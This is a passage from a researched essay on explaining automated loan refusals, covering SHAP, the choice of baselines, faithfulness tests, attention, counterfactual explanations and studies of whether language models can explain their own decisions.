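where n is the number of inputs, s is the number in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when input i becomes known after those in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. In other words, the computer reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each input brings.

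No other way of dividing the total meets all four of these conditions:

- the scores add up to the total (efficiency);
- two inputs that always contribute equally get equal scores (symmetry);
- an input that never contributes gets zero (dummy);
- if one game is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs (linearity).

Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from slightly different conditions. One condition, consistency, requires that the score for income not fall if a bank changes its model so that income contributes more than before, whatever the other inputs are. They also showed that LIME's method of fitting a weighted sum gives the Shapley values if it uses one particular set of weights, and that the scores from LIME's usual weights can violate the conditions.

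The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Five inputs have 32 combinations of known and unknown, and 20 inputs have more than a million, so most software estimates the scores from a sample.

### The refused loan, worked by hand

In a simplified case, the bank's model has only two inputs, income and debt, and returns a probability of approval. The average probability is 0.70 for all applicants, 0.55 for those with the woman's income, 0.50 for those with her debts, and 0.20 for those with both. SHAP has to divide the change from 0.70 to 0.20, or −0.50, between the inputs, which can be revealed in two orders.

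| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15 | 0.20 − 0.55 = −0.35 |
| Debt, then income | 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 | 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 |
| Average | −0.225 | −0.275 |

The two averages sum to −0.50. Alone, her income would lower the probability by 0.15 and her debts by 0.20, a total of 0.35. The remaining 0.15 arises because the model lowers the probability further when low income and high debts occur together. SHAP splits this extra amount equally, so each input gets another −0.075.

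The bank could then send her a ranked list:

1. Existing debts: −27.5 percentage points
2. Monthly income: −22.5 percentage points

In practice the letter might give only the names of the factors, in this order. The scores are also easy to misread. The −27.5 for debt does not mean that paying off her loans would raise her probability by 27.5 points. Making her debts unknown again would raise it by 35 points, from 0.20 to 0.55, and paying them off is a different change from that.

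### Why it suited the law and the principles

Such a list matches what lawmakers and ethics committees were asking for. It explains a single decision, as Recital 71 of the GDPR envisages, and names inputs that the applicant will recognise from the form. Each input has a score, so the main factors are easy to pick out. Because the scores add up to a known total, the list looks much like an old-fashioned scorecard, even though the model may have thousands of trees. The bank also does not need to disclose its formula, which helps if the formula is a trade secret.

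LIME and SHAP also made explanations easy to produce. With LIME, Ribeiro and his co-authors could explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. A bank could buy a model from a supplier and add an explanation to every letter without changing the model. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) reports that some researchers speculated that Shapley values might be the only method that complied with the GDPR's right to explanation. That was optimistic, because the regulation does not mention any method, and later tests showed that attribution scores can mislead. Another problem lies in what the scores measure, so no test of the software can remove it.

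### Compared with whom?

The −0.50 in the worked example is the difference between the woman's result and the average applicant's, but the bank could have compared her with someone else. If it compared her only with people who owe as much as she does, their average would be 0.50 and the difference to explain would be −0.30. Her debts would get a score of zero because they would no longer distinguish her from the comparison group, and her income would get the full −0.30. The main reason for the refusal would change even though the model and her file stayed the same. Similarly, if the bank compared her only with applicants from her own postcode, postcode would get a score of zero, however heavily the model penalised it.

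Merrick and Taly found a milder version of this in data from Lending Club, an American online lender. Their model estimated a 0.28 probability that a high-income borrower would default, which they treated as a rejection. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, whose average estimated probability was 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts scored 0.10, while income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio each scored 0.00. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants only, those three inputs scored between 0.02 and 0.03. A borrower who saw only the first set of scores would have thought that income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio played no part in the rejection.

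The choice of comparison applicants can also change which reason comes first. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) compared simulated refused applicants with others who had only just passed. They chose the passing applicants either at random or by picking those the model treated most like the refused applicant. Switching between these methods changed the leading reason for 32% of the refusals, whereas replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulated defaults changed it for only about 7%.

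Sudjianto and Burakov describe one applicant who had recently been more than 90 days late on a payment and was using 53% of their available credit. In the comparison with the random group, late payments accounted for 1.87 units of a gap of 1.76, and credit use for −0.07. The units are log odds, a rescaled probability, and one score can exceed the gap when others are negative. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, but they used only 27% of their credit on average. In the comparison with that group, credit use scored 1.14 and late payments 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change between the two comparisons was especially large. Both kinds of comparison seem reasonable, and American rules do not settle which one to use. According to their paper, the official interpretations of Regulation B, which requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, describe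 comparisons both with applicants at or just above the passing score and with all applicants.

Nair and colleagues say that refused applicants are commonly compared with someone near the best possible value on every input, and they think a typical value such as the median is more reasonable. A lender could also use the nearest point at which it would have approved the loan, perhaps counting only inputs that the applicant can change. Nair and colleagues' method accepts any of these.

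An explanation can rely on a comparison and still be true. Merrick and Taly cite psychological research suggesting that people normally explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. For example, a student who gets a B+ wants to know how the essay differed from those that got an A−, and a comparison with the class average is not much help. But a ranked list of factors usually doesn't state the comparison behind it. The Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", and the model did not use the comparison group to score the woman. The bank added it afterwards. The bank could at least write "compared with applicants we narrowly accepted" at the top of the list, so that she knows the list explains why her score differed from theirs.

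### What "unknown" means

Most models cannot run with a missing input, so treating an input as unknown means choosing a value to replace it. Zero is a common choice but often a poor one, since an income of zero means poverty and a debt of zero means good financial health. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the zero baseline "often pathological". *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that, for images, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline must give every black pixel a score of zero, because the pixel does not differ from the baseline. If a classifier relied on a dog's black fur, the attribution map would leave the fur out.

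An alternative is to fill the gap with values from real people, which can be done in two ways. The definition of SHAP uses people who match the applicant on the known inputs. If only her income is known, the software averages over applicants with the same income. This keeps the combinations realistic, but it can credit an input with the effect of others that tend to accompany it. Merrick and Taly give the example of a removal company whose model recommends every man and no woman. The model ignores lifting ability, which is also in the data, but all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, SHAP therefore gives sex and lifting ability 0.05 each. To an auditor looking for discrimination, the model would seem to rely on lifting ability as much as sex.

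The other way is to take the missing values from applicants in general, whether or not they match her. Many practical versions of SHAP do this. Lifting then gets zero and sex gets 0.10, which is correct. However, the software may combine one person's age with another's length of employment, so that the model scores a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. No such person appears in the model's training data, so the score may mean very little. Sudjianto and Burakov reduce the problem by keeping related inputs together. They always replace a card balance, its credit limit and the percentage in use as a group, because otherwise the three figures would be inconsistent.

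These choices undermine the claim that Shapley's conditions lead to a single correct answer. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that different ways of removing an input give such different results that the proof of uniqueness becomes meaningless. The proof shows how to divide a total once someone has defined v(S), but not how to define it. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a simple model to predict the progress of diabetes. The model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but the matching method still gave those seven non-zero scores. Their analysis also shows that if nobody else in the data shares any of the woman's exact figures, the method gives every input the same score regardless of how the model uses it, because any one figure is enough to identify her.

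Averaging over many baselines is now common, partly because it avoids depending on one arbitrary choice, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains. But the average can hide large effects that offset each other. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day scored only 3 in a prediction of 210 rentals, although it was the largest factor in over 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the prediction compared with some hours and lowered it compared with others, so the effects nearly cancelled out. Researchers are still looking for a less arbitrary reference point. *FRInGe* (2026), for example, defines it by the model's predictions instead of its inputs. More practically for credit, *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) argues that the application must dictate the choice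 of baseline. A bank would then have to decide what its applicants need to know before running the software.

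## Whether attribution scores are true to the model

Even if the bank picks a sensible comparison and states it in the letter, its ranked list could still misdescribe the model. This is hard to check because nobody has a list of the model's true reasons, so researchers test attribution indirectly. Some damage a model and check whether the scores change, and some build a model whose real reason they already know. Others compare several methods on one decision, or work out mathematically what a reader could learn from the scores.

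### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a network should change if the network changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps for image classifiers do. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one block of layers after another, starting at the output. After each step they recomputed the maps and measured how similar they were to the originals. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If a method gives the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map cannot show what the network learned about the relationship between pictures and their labels.

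When the network's weights were randomized, plain gradient maps changed a great deal, and so did those from GradCAM, which draws a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gives much cleaner maps, but they stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that finds outlines without a trained model.

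The Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the model's weights had been randomized, but its positive and negative scores were jumbled almost as soon as randomization began. The method multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the picture stays visible in the map whatever the slopes are. Someone who checked the map by eye would see the bird and think the map was still sound.

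Two teams have since disputed how much the test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that many test images contain a single object, so a map for an untrained network may highlight that object just because nothing else is there. They pasted pairs of photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only the object from one group of objects. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one, so it passed this version of the test.

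Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a worse problem: a map of pure noise gets an excellent score because it never resembles the previous map. In a different test, they blurred the parts of an image that a map rated highest and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation did clearly better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. Part of their explanation is that randomizing the weights near the output leaves the earlier layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomization.

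The scrambling test is still useful for catching a method that ignores the model, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness. Researchers sometimes treat a pass as stronger evidence than it is. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) concludes from low similarity after scrambling that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", although noise would have given low similarity too.

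### A racist classifier with an innocent explanation

Auditors want to use attribution to find discrimination, but the company they are auditing may not want them to find any. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how such a company could cheat. LIME and SHAP both query the model with altered copies of a real case, and the attack exploits the fact that these copies often look unlike any real person.

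1. Build the biased classifier that the company wants to use.
2. Make altered copies of real cases, as LIME or SHAP would, and train a second classifier to tell them from the originals.
3. Build a harmless classifier that relies on an irrelevant feature.
4. Combine them, so that real cases go to the biased classifier and altered copies go to the harmless one.

Slack and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that American defendants will reoffend. Their biased classifier rated defendants high-risk if they were African-American and considered nothing else. They did the same with data on crime in American communities, and with German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, where the classifier used only gender.

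| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME put the irrelevant feature first | 100% of cases | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP no longer put race or gender first | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| Disguised classifier still gave the biased answer (LIME version) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same (SHAP version) | 91% | 75% | 80% |

The attack was less effective against SHAP. When it used two irrelevant features instead of one, it removed race from first place in only 67% of the COMPAS cases. The disguise also changed some decisions, as the SHAP version for German Credit gave a different answer from the biased classifier for one applicant in five.

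The attack has other limits. A disguise made for LIME did not work against SHAP, so the company would need to guess the auditor's method. The disguise also changes only the explanations, so anyone who compared the classifier's decisions for real men and women in the German data would see the discrimination. But that comparison requires many applicants' results, and the woman has only her own letter. If a bank used this trick on her, she would receive a list of factors that left out her gender, even though it had decided the outcome.

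### Several methods, several answers

Even an honest bank, as most presumably are, has to choose an explanation method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

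Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Their measures included the share of top features that two explanations have in common, the share that also have the same rank, and the correlation between the full rankings. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, which has seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked features in roughly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features, and most on news text, where for most pairs the top 11 words had the same rank in fewer than one case in ten. On image patches, LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90, but on single pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies, had a correlation of 0.001.

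Some of this is expected, because a gradient describes the effect of a small change from the woman's present income, while a SHAP score describes the effect of her income differing from other applicants'. Both can be correct and still rank income differently. But she can't tell from a letter headed "main reasons for our decision" which of the two she is reading.

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. People who chose by intuition were judging plausibility, which defeats the purpose of an audit, because an auditor who expects a sensible model will pick the explanation that makes the model look sensible. The paper's summary adds that 86% of responses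 showed arbitrary rules of thumb or no solution, but this figure comes from only 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that attribution methods agree more. The bank would then not have to choose between conflicting scores, but two methods can agree and still both be wrong about how the model reached its decision.

Scores can also change when the bank retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of income and debt-to-income ratio, which tend to be correlated. A model can get much the same information from either, so which one it relies on depends on chance during training. Across 20 retrainings on the same data, income might rank first about half the time. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can do all three of the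 following: be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. It also reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

Their theorem is about a feature's importance to a model as a whole, and SHAP may describe each retrained model correctly. The bank could therefore send her a true list, even though training with a different random seed would have produced a different one. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The average is stable, but it may not describe the model that refused her. It would better fit the Court of Justice's test of what the controller "actually applied" if the bank also used all 25 models to make the decision.

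### What the scores cannot settle

The woman's most practical question is whether a higher income would help. A negative score for income seems to answer it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which the journal PNAS published in 2024, the main theorem shows that for a large class of models the score may be no better than a guess. It has conditions on the method and on the model:

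- The method is complete: its scores add up to the difference from the average baseline output.
- It is linear. If a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary around the applicant's value, and at least some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes she is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple straight-line behaviour further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

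SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear. Suppose the woman adopts some rule for reading the income score, such as "if it is negative, earn more". Call the rule's guaranteed chance of being right when more income would help its specificity, and its guaranteed chance of being right when more income would not help its sensitivity. "Guaranteed" here means for the least favourable model in each group. The theorem then says

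specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss is right 50% of the time in both situations. A rule guaranteed to be right 90% of the time in one situation can be guaranteed to be right at most 10% of the time in the other. Someone could do as well by ignoring the score and answering "yes" nine times out of ten.

The proof depends on the baseline. A complete method must account for the whole difference in the model's output between the woman and the baseline applicants, so her income score depends partly on how the model treats people whose incomes are quite different from hers. One can leave the model unchanged near her income and change it elsewhere to give the score any value. Two models can therefore give her the same income score even though a €200 raise would help her under one and hurt her under the other.

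*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is unsurprising, since one number per feature shouldn't be expected to capture a very complicated function. Its theorems show that such scores fail even for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and it recommends scoring groups of features together. The objection seems only partly fair, because the models in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof need only a few linear pieces. A better reason to be cautious about applying their theorem is that it concerns the worst case, and the scores may be much more reliable for a model that a bank has trained on real data.

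Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at typical cases. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them on credit approval, and changed one feature at a time to see how the output changed. They checked whether the attribution scores predicted the direction of the change, or whether the scores predicted if the output would change much at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, though not on images.

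Despite the theorem, all these methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and the gradient still describes the effect of a tiny change. As written, the theorem also does not cover collections of decision trees, although a similar construction with steps in place of slopes would probably extend it to them. SHAP still divides up a difference, as it is defined to do, but it is a mistake to read that division as advice.

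The bank can also rerun the model with a higher income and see how its output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs, a practical number for a credit-scoring model, would be enough to detect more than 90% of the time whether a fairly smooth model responds to small changes in any of ten features.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the provider responsible for this sort of checking. The bank would attach a card to each explanation, stating in ordinary language what the reader can and cannot conclude from it. For SHAP, the card would include several explanations to show how stable the scores are, and evidence of whether they connect to the prediction. The latter is possible only if the features do not interact strongly. The woman's income and debts did interact in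 the worked example, so an accurate card might have to include a warning that she can conclude little from the scores.

### Models that are readable from the start

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (Rudin, 2019) rejected post-hoc explanation of black-box models altogether. Such an explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, the bank could use the explanation instead. It must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the applicant cannot know whether it is wrong about her case. Rudin wanted banks, courts and hospitals to use models that people can read directly, such as scorecards and short lists of rules. One of her examples uses three rules to predict rearrest from age, sex and number of previous offences, and is about as accurate as the commercial COMPAS software. She suggested that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an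 equally accurate readable model exists.

For data of this kind, the test accuracies in Krishna and colleagues' appendix hardly support the usual objection to readable models, that they are less accurate. Krishna and colleagues give this objection as the reason for the interest in post-hoc methods.

| Model | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 0.84 | 0.74 |
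| Boosted trees | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 0.70 |

These datasets are small. The German test set has 200 applicants, so the random forest's lead over logistic regression amounts to two people. A lender with millions of records might find that a complex model does better. Under Rudin's argument, the lender would still have to try the readable model first and measure the difference. This seems right for credit scoring, especially now that the Court of Justice does not accept complexity as an excuse. A scorecard's explanation is the calculation itself, so it is faithful to the model. The lender would still have to choose a comparison before calling one factor the main reason.

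Rudin's case is strongest for tables of meaningful features. Nobody has a three-rule model that can read a covering letter and write a reply.

### The dispute over attention

In language processing, researchers' first debate about faithfulness was about attention, a mechanism that seemed to provide an explanation without extra work. Attention gives each word in a text a weight, and the network combines the words in those proportions. Many papers printed the weights as a heat map and treated the darkest words as the reasons for the output.

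Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of networks that classified texts and answered questions. They found that the weights generally correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out. Keeping the rest of the network fixed, they also often found very different weights that gave nearly the same output. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", but weights that emphasised an uninformative word led to the same verdict. They argued that if both sets of weights fit the prediction, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

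*Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply the same year, argued that swapping in new attention weights for one text at a time shows little about what a trained network would do, because a network learns those weights together with its other parameters. They instead trained complete networks to copy the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the originals. A simpler model did worse with the resulting weights than with the original ones, which suggests that the original weights carried information about which words mattered. They also found tasks where giving every word equal weight barely reduced accuracy, so the learned weights could explain little about the predictions on those tasks.

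Much of the dispute was about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that attention might offer one plausible account among several, whereas Jain and Wallace had tested whether it was the one correct account. A person contesting a decision needs the correct account. The heat map is also harder to draw for today's language models, which have many layers, each with many sets of attention weights.

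### Attribution for generated text

A classifier that reads a film review gives one verdict, so one heat map is enough. A language model makes a separate prediction for each token, which is a word or part of a word. If the woman's file has 2,000 tokens and the model's reply has 400, scoring every file token for every reply token gives 800,000 scores. Most of them would not interest her. After "We are unable to", for example, the next word depends largely on grammar. The words already written also become inputs to each new prediction. The bank could explain only the token that states the decision, such as "refuse", but the text several sentences earlier may already have determined the refusal.

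A language model's inputs also make less useful explanations than a credit scorer's. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, observes that traditional models can often be explained through fixed features, while language models generate text from unlabelled internal representations. An applicant can dispute "monthly income" as a reason, but not a high score for a comma or the second half of a long word. Methods that score whole phrases avoid the worst of this, but someone must then decide where a phrase begins and ends. Krishna and colleagues also found that the methods they tested disagreed badly on news passages of about 44 words.

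Computation and access are further obstacles. Krishna and colleagues needed 500 altered copies of each news text before the LIME and SHAP scores stabilized. For a large language model, that would mean running the model 500 more times on altered copies of the woman's file to explain one letter. Gradients take less computation, but many of the leading models are available only through a company's online interface, and a bank that rents such a model cannot compute its gradients.

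Researchers have responded by asking for less detail. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) still lists feature attribution among the ways to explain a single output. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) presents a recent version that makes small changes to the prompt, measures how much the meaning of the whole answer changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does. The user gets one heat map for the entire answer and needs no access to the model's internals. The paper reports reliable scores on GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The measure of meaning may also suit decisions poorly. It compares the words in two answers by how similar their meanings are, so a letter that changes only from "approved" to "refused" might count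 as a small shift, while a friendlier rewording of the same refusal might count as a large one.

Context attribution has the narrower aim of finding which passages in the supplied documents led to a particular statement. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) removes sentences at random and records how much less likely the model becomes to write the same statement. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduces the computation needed by using attention weights. The paper regards these weights as unreliable when read directly, so its method uses the results of removing text to learn which sets of weights predict a passage's real effect. It matched methods that need many more runs of the model.

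This is useful for checking whether a summary is based on the document, and for finding a planted sentence that has taken over an answer. For the refused loan, it could show that the refusal depended on the paragraph about the woman's employment, which she could then check for mistakes. But she still would not know whether the refusal depended on her eight months in the job, the name of her employer or the way she described the job.

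## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation describes what a model outputs when it is run again on changed data. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to explain automated decisions without describing the model. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. The Court of Justice later suggested this form of explanation in CK's case.

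Wachter and colleagues argued that an explanation should help people understand why they got a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better one. In their view, none of these aims requires knowledge of the model's internal logic. If a bank tells an applicant it refused them because they earn £30,000, and they earn £40,000, they can dispute the decision without the bank disclosing its formula or anyone else's data. Wachter and colleagues wanted organisations to explain every automated decision in this way, including favourable ones and those outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

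### Finding the nearest change

There are usually many changes that would have produced a different result, so the method looks for the smallest. In training, a computer keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the model's weights. Here it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input:

arg min over x′, max over λ of [λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)]

The applicant's real data are x, the changed data are x′, f is the model and y′ is the result she wanted. The first term penalises a result that misses y′, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggested

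d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where k runs over the inputs. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between one person's value and the median, so a change counts for less if people vary a lot on that input. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that change only one or two inputs, which are easier to put in a letter.

Suppose a bank approves a loan if monthly income divided by 100, minus debt divided by 1,000, is at least 12. An applicant who earns €1,800 and owes €9,000 scores 18 − 9 = 9. She would have passed with an income of €2,100 (21 − 9 = 12), with debts of €6,000 (18 − 6 = 12), or with smaller changes to both. All of these explanations are true, but which one is "nearest" depends on how distance is measured. In the table, the MAD for income is €500, and the last two columns assume different MADs for debt.

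| Change | Distance in plain euros | Debt MAD of €4,000 | Debt MAD of €6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn €300 more | 300 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Owe €3,000 less | 3,000 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Earn €150 more and owe €1,500 less | 1,650 | 0.675 | 0.55 |

The letter will tell her to earn more if the bank's other applicants have fairly similar debts, and to pay off some debt if their debts vary more widely, even though the rule and her own file are the same in both cases. Wachter and colleagues did not think one distance measure was right for every case, and often preferred to give people several counterfactuals. Giving her several seems right here, because a letter that mentions only income would leave her thinking that a pay rise was necessary, when it is only sufficient. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and shows that nearly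 all existing methods produce one family of sufficient reasons.

### Changes that nobody can make

The nearest change may also be useless to her. Her employer may not offer a rise, and paying off €3,000 from a salary of €1,800 could take years. Some inputs, such as race, cannot change at all. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. Early versions of the search returned nonsense, such as a grade average of −1.6. After they fixed this, the explanation for one student was that they would have had an average predicted grade with an exam score of 33.5 and "if you were 'white'".

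This is useless as advice but good evidence that the network treated Black students differently. But a letter that does not mention race is no evidence that race didn't matter, because the white students' counterfactuals did not change race even though they came from the same network.

Some applicants have no recourse, because nothing they can do would change the decision. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) proves that this can happen with models that add up points. For example, a bank might require three points for approval, give one point for each of three things an applicant can change, and deduct two for a past bankruptcy. Anyone who has been bankrupt can then reach one point at most. The paper also proves that everyone has recourse if the score depends on at least one input that people can change without limit. Income meets this condition in theory, but in practice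 people can't raise it without limit.

Even a possible change can have side effects. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that a counterfactual describes the situation a person needs to reach but not the actions that would get them there. If the woman moves to a new job to earn €2,100, her years in her current job fall to zero, and a model that uses that number may reject her again. Karimi and colleagues would look for the smallest set of actions that works, using a causal model of how each action affects the other inputs. Wachter and colleagues had left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build. Their method is more reliable when the applicant is looking for mistakes in her file, since correcting a wrong income figure does not change her job history.

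*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) adds that such advice assumes that the model stays the same over time and that its inputs matter only for this decision. An applicant who sells her car to pay off debts may get the loan but lose her transport to work. The paper also warns that these explanations give decision makers unchecked power, since a bank with two true explanations can give the one that suits it.

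### Asking a language model about its own answer

A language model that has refused a loan can also write a counterfactual explanation of its own decision, such as "I would have approved this application with an income of €2,100." Ordinary counterfactual software finds such a figure by trying different inputs until the outcome changes, but the language model may write one down without having tested it.

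Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models on six datasets. The models sometimes struggled to produce a counterfactual. When they did produce one, their answer to the changed input often differed from the one they had predicted.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also measured whether the change was larger than necessary. This required knowing the smallest change that would work, so they built three small datasets containing every possible combination of two to four inputs. The models had to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each model first answered for every combination, which showed exactly where its answers changed. It then wrote a counterfactual for each case, which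 the researchers gave back to it in a new conversation.

When simply asked for a counterfactual, the seven models nearly always gave one that changed their prediction as required, but they usually altered the input far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time. However, in 46% of the house-price cases where it had to raise its prediction above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Such a counterfactual explains little, because a house that large would obviously cost more.

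When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would alter the outcome, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the exact smallest change only 15% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task. The reasoning models could pick the closest of four candidates at least 98% of the time, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. The researchers read 30 of one model's reasoning traces and found that it treated the classifier as a separate system and never tried to predict its own answers. Telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for correctly predicting how it would behave in another conversation.

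Newer models have since replaced all seven, and some evidence suggests that larger models do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten open models to edit film reviews and short factual passages so that their own verdict would flip. On the reviews, with a plain prompt, the smallest Llama model succeeded 3% of the time and the largest 82%. Across the study, each doubling in size went with a gain of about 12 percentage points. But this is an easier test of self-knowledge, because changing "dull" to "engaging" would flip almost any reader's verdict, so a model can pass by knowing about film reviews in general.

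Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the important words before editing them. The edits then more closely matched the passages that human annotators had marked, but they did not flip the verdict more reliably, so the explanations became more plausible without becoming more faithful. Compressing a model to save memory can also make its counterfactuals worse, according to *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026). There were exceptions, so a bank would have to test the version it runs.

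### A true reason that doesn't help

A bank or benefits office may instead let fixed rules make the decision and use a language model only to write the letter explaining it. The explanation ought to be easier to produce, because the model can read the rules. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested whether people could act on such letters.

In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. The explanation from the model Gemma-4-12B correctly gave the family's assets as over the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be refused again, this time because of the home.

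In the two-route loan example, income and debt counted towards one total, so either change was enough. Here the rules apply separately, and the family has to satisfy all of them. Arunkumar V calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if some change to the facts it cites would turn the refusal into an approval while the person's request stays the same. So a single true reason is recourse-valid only if it shares a fact with every other reason for the refusal.

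The study used seven sets of rules. Four control access to computer systems, and the other three cover food assistance, public housing and student aid in the US. In six of the seven, 95% to 100% of refusals with several reasons had no single reason that would suffice. The exception was a set of permissions for a code-sharing site, where all the reasons involved the user's role.

From each set, Arunkumar V drew 30 refusals with several reasons and 30 with one, or 420 in all. Twenty models received the rules, the request and the decision, and wrote two to four sentences for an audit log, five times per case. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program worked out whether changing them could help. A human check of 200 explanations led to the same verdict in 95% of cases. These are the shares of recourse-valid explanations for the 210 refusals with several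 reasons:

| Model | Usual prompt | Asked to name every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23% | 84% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 24% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 80% |
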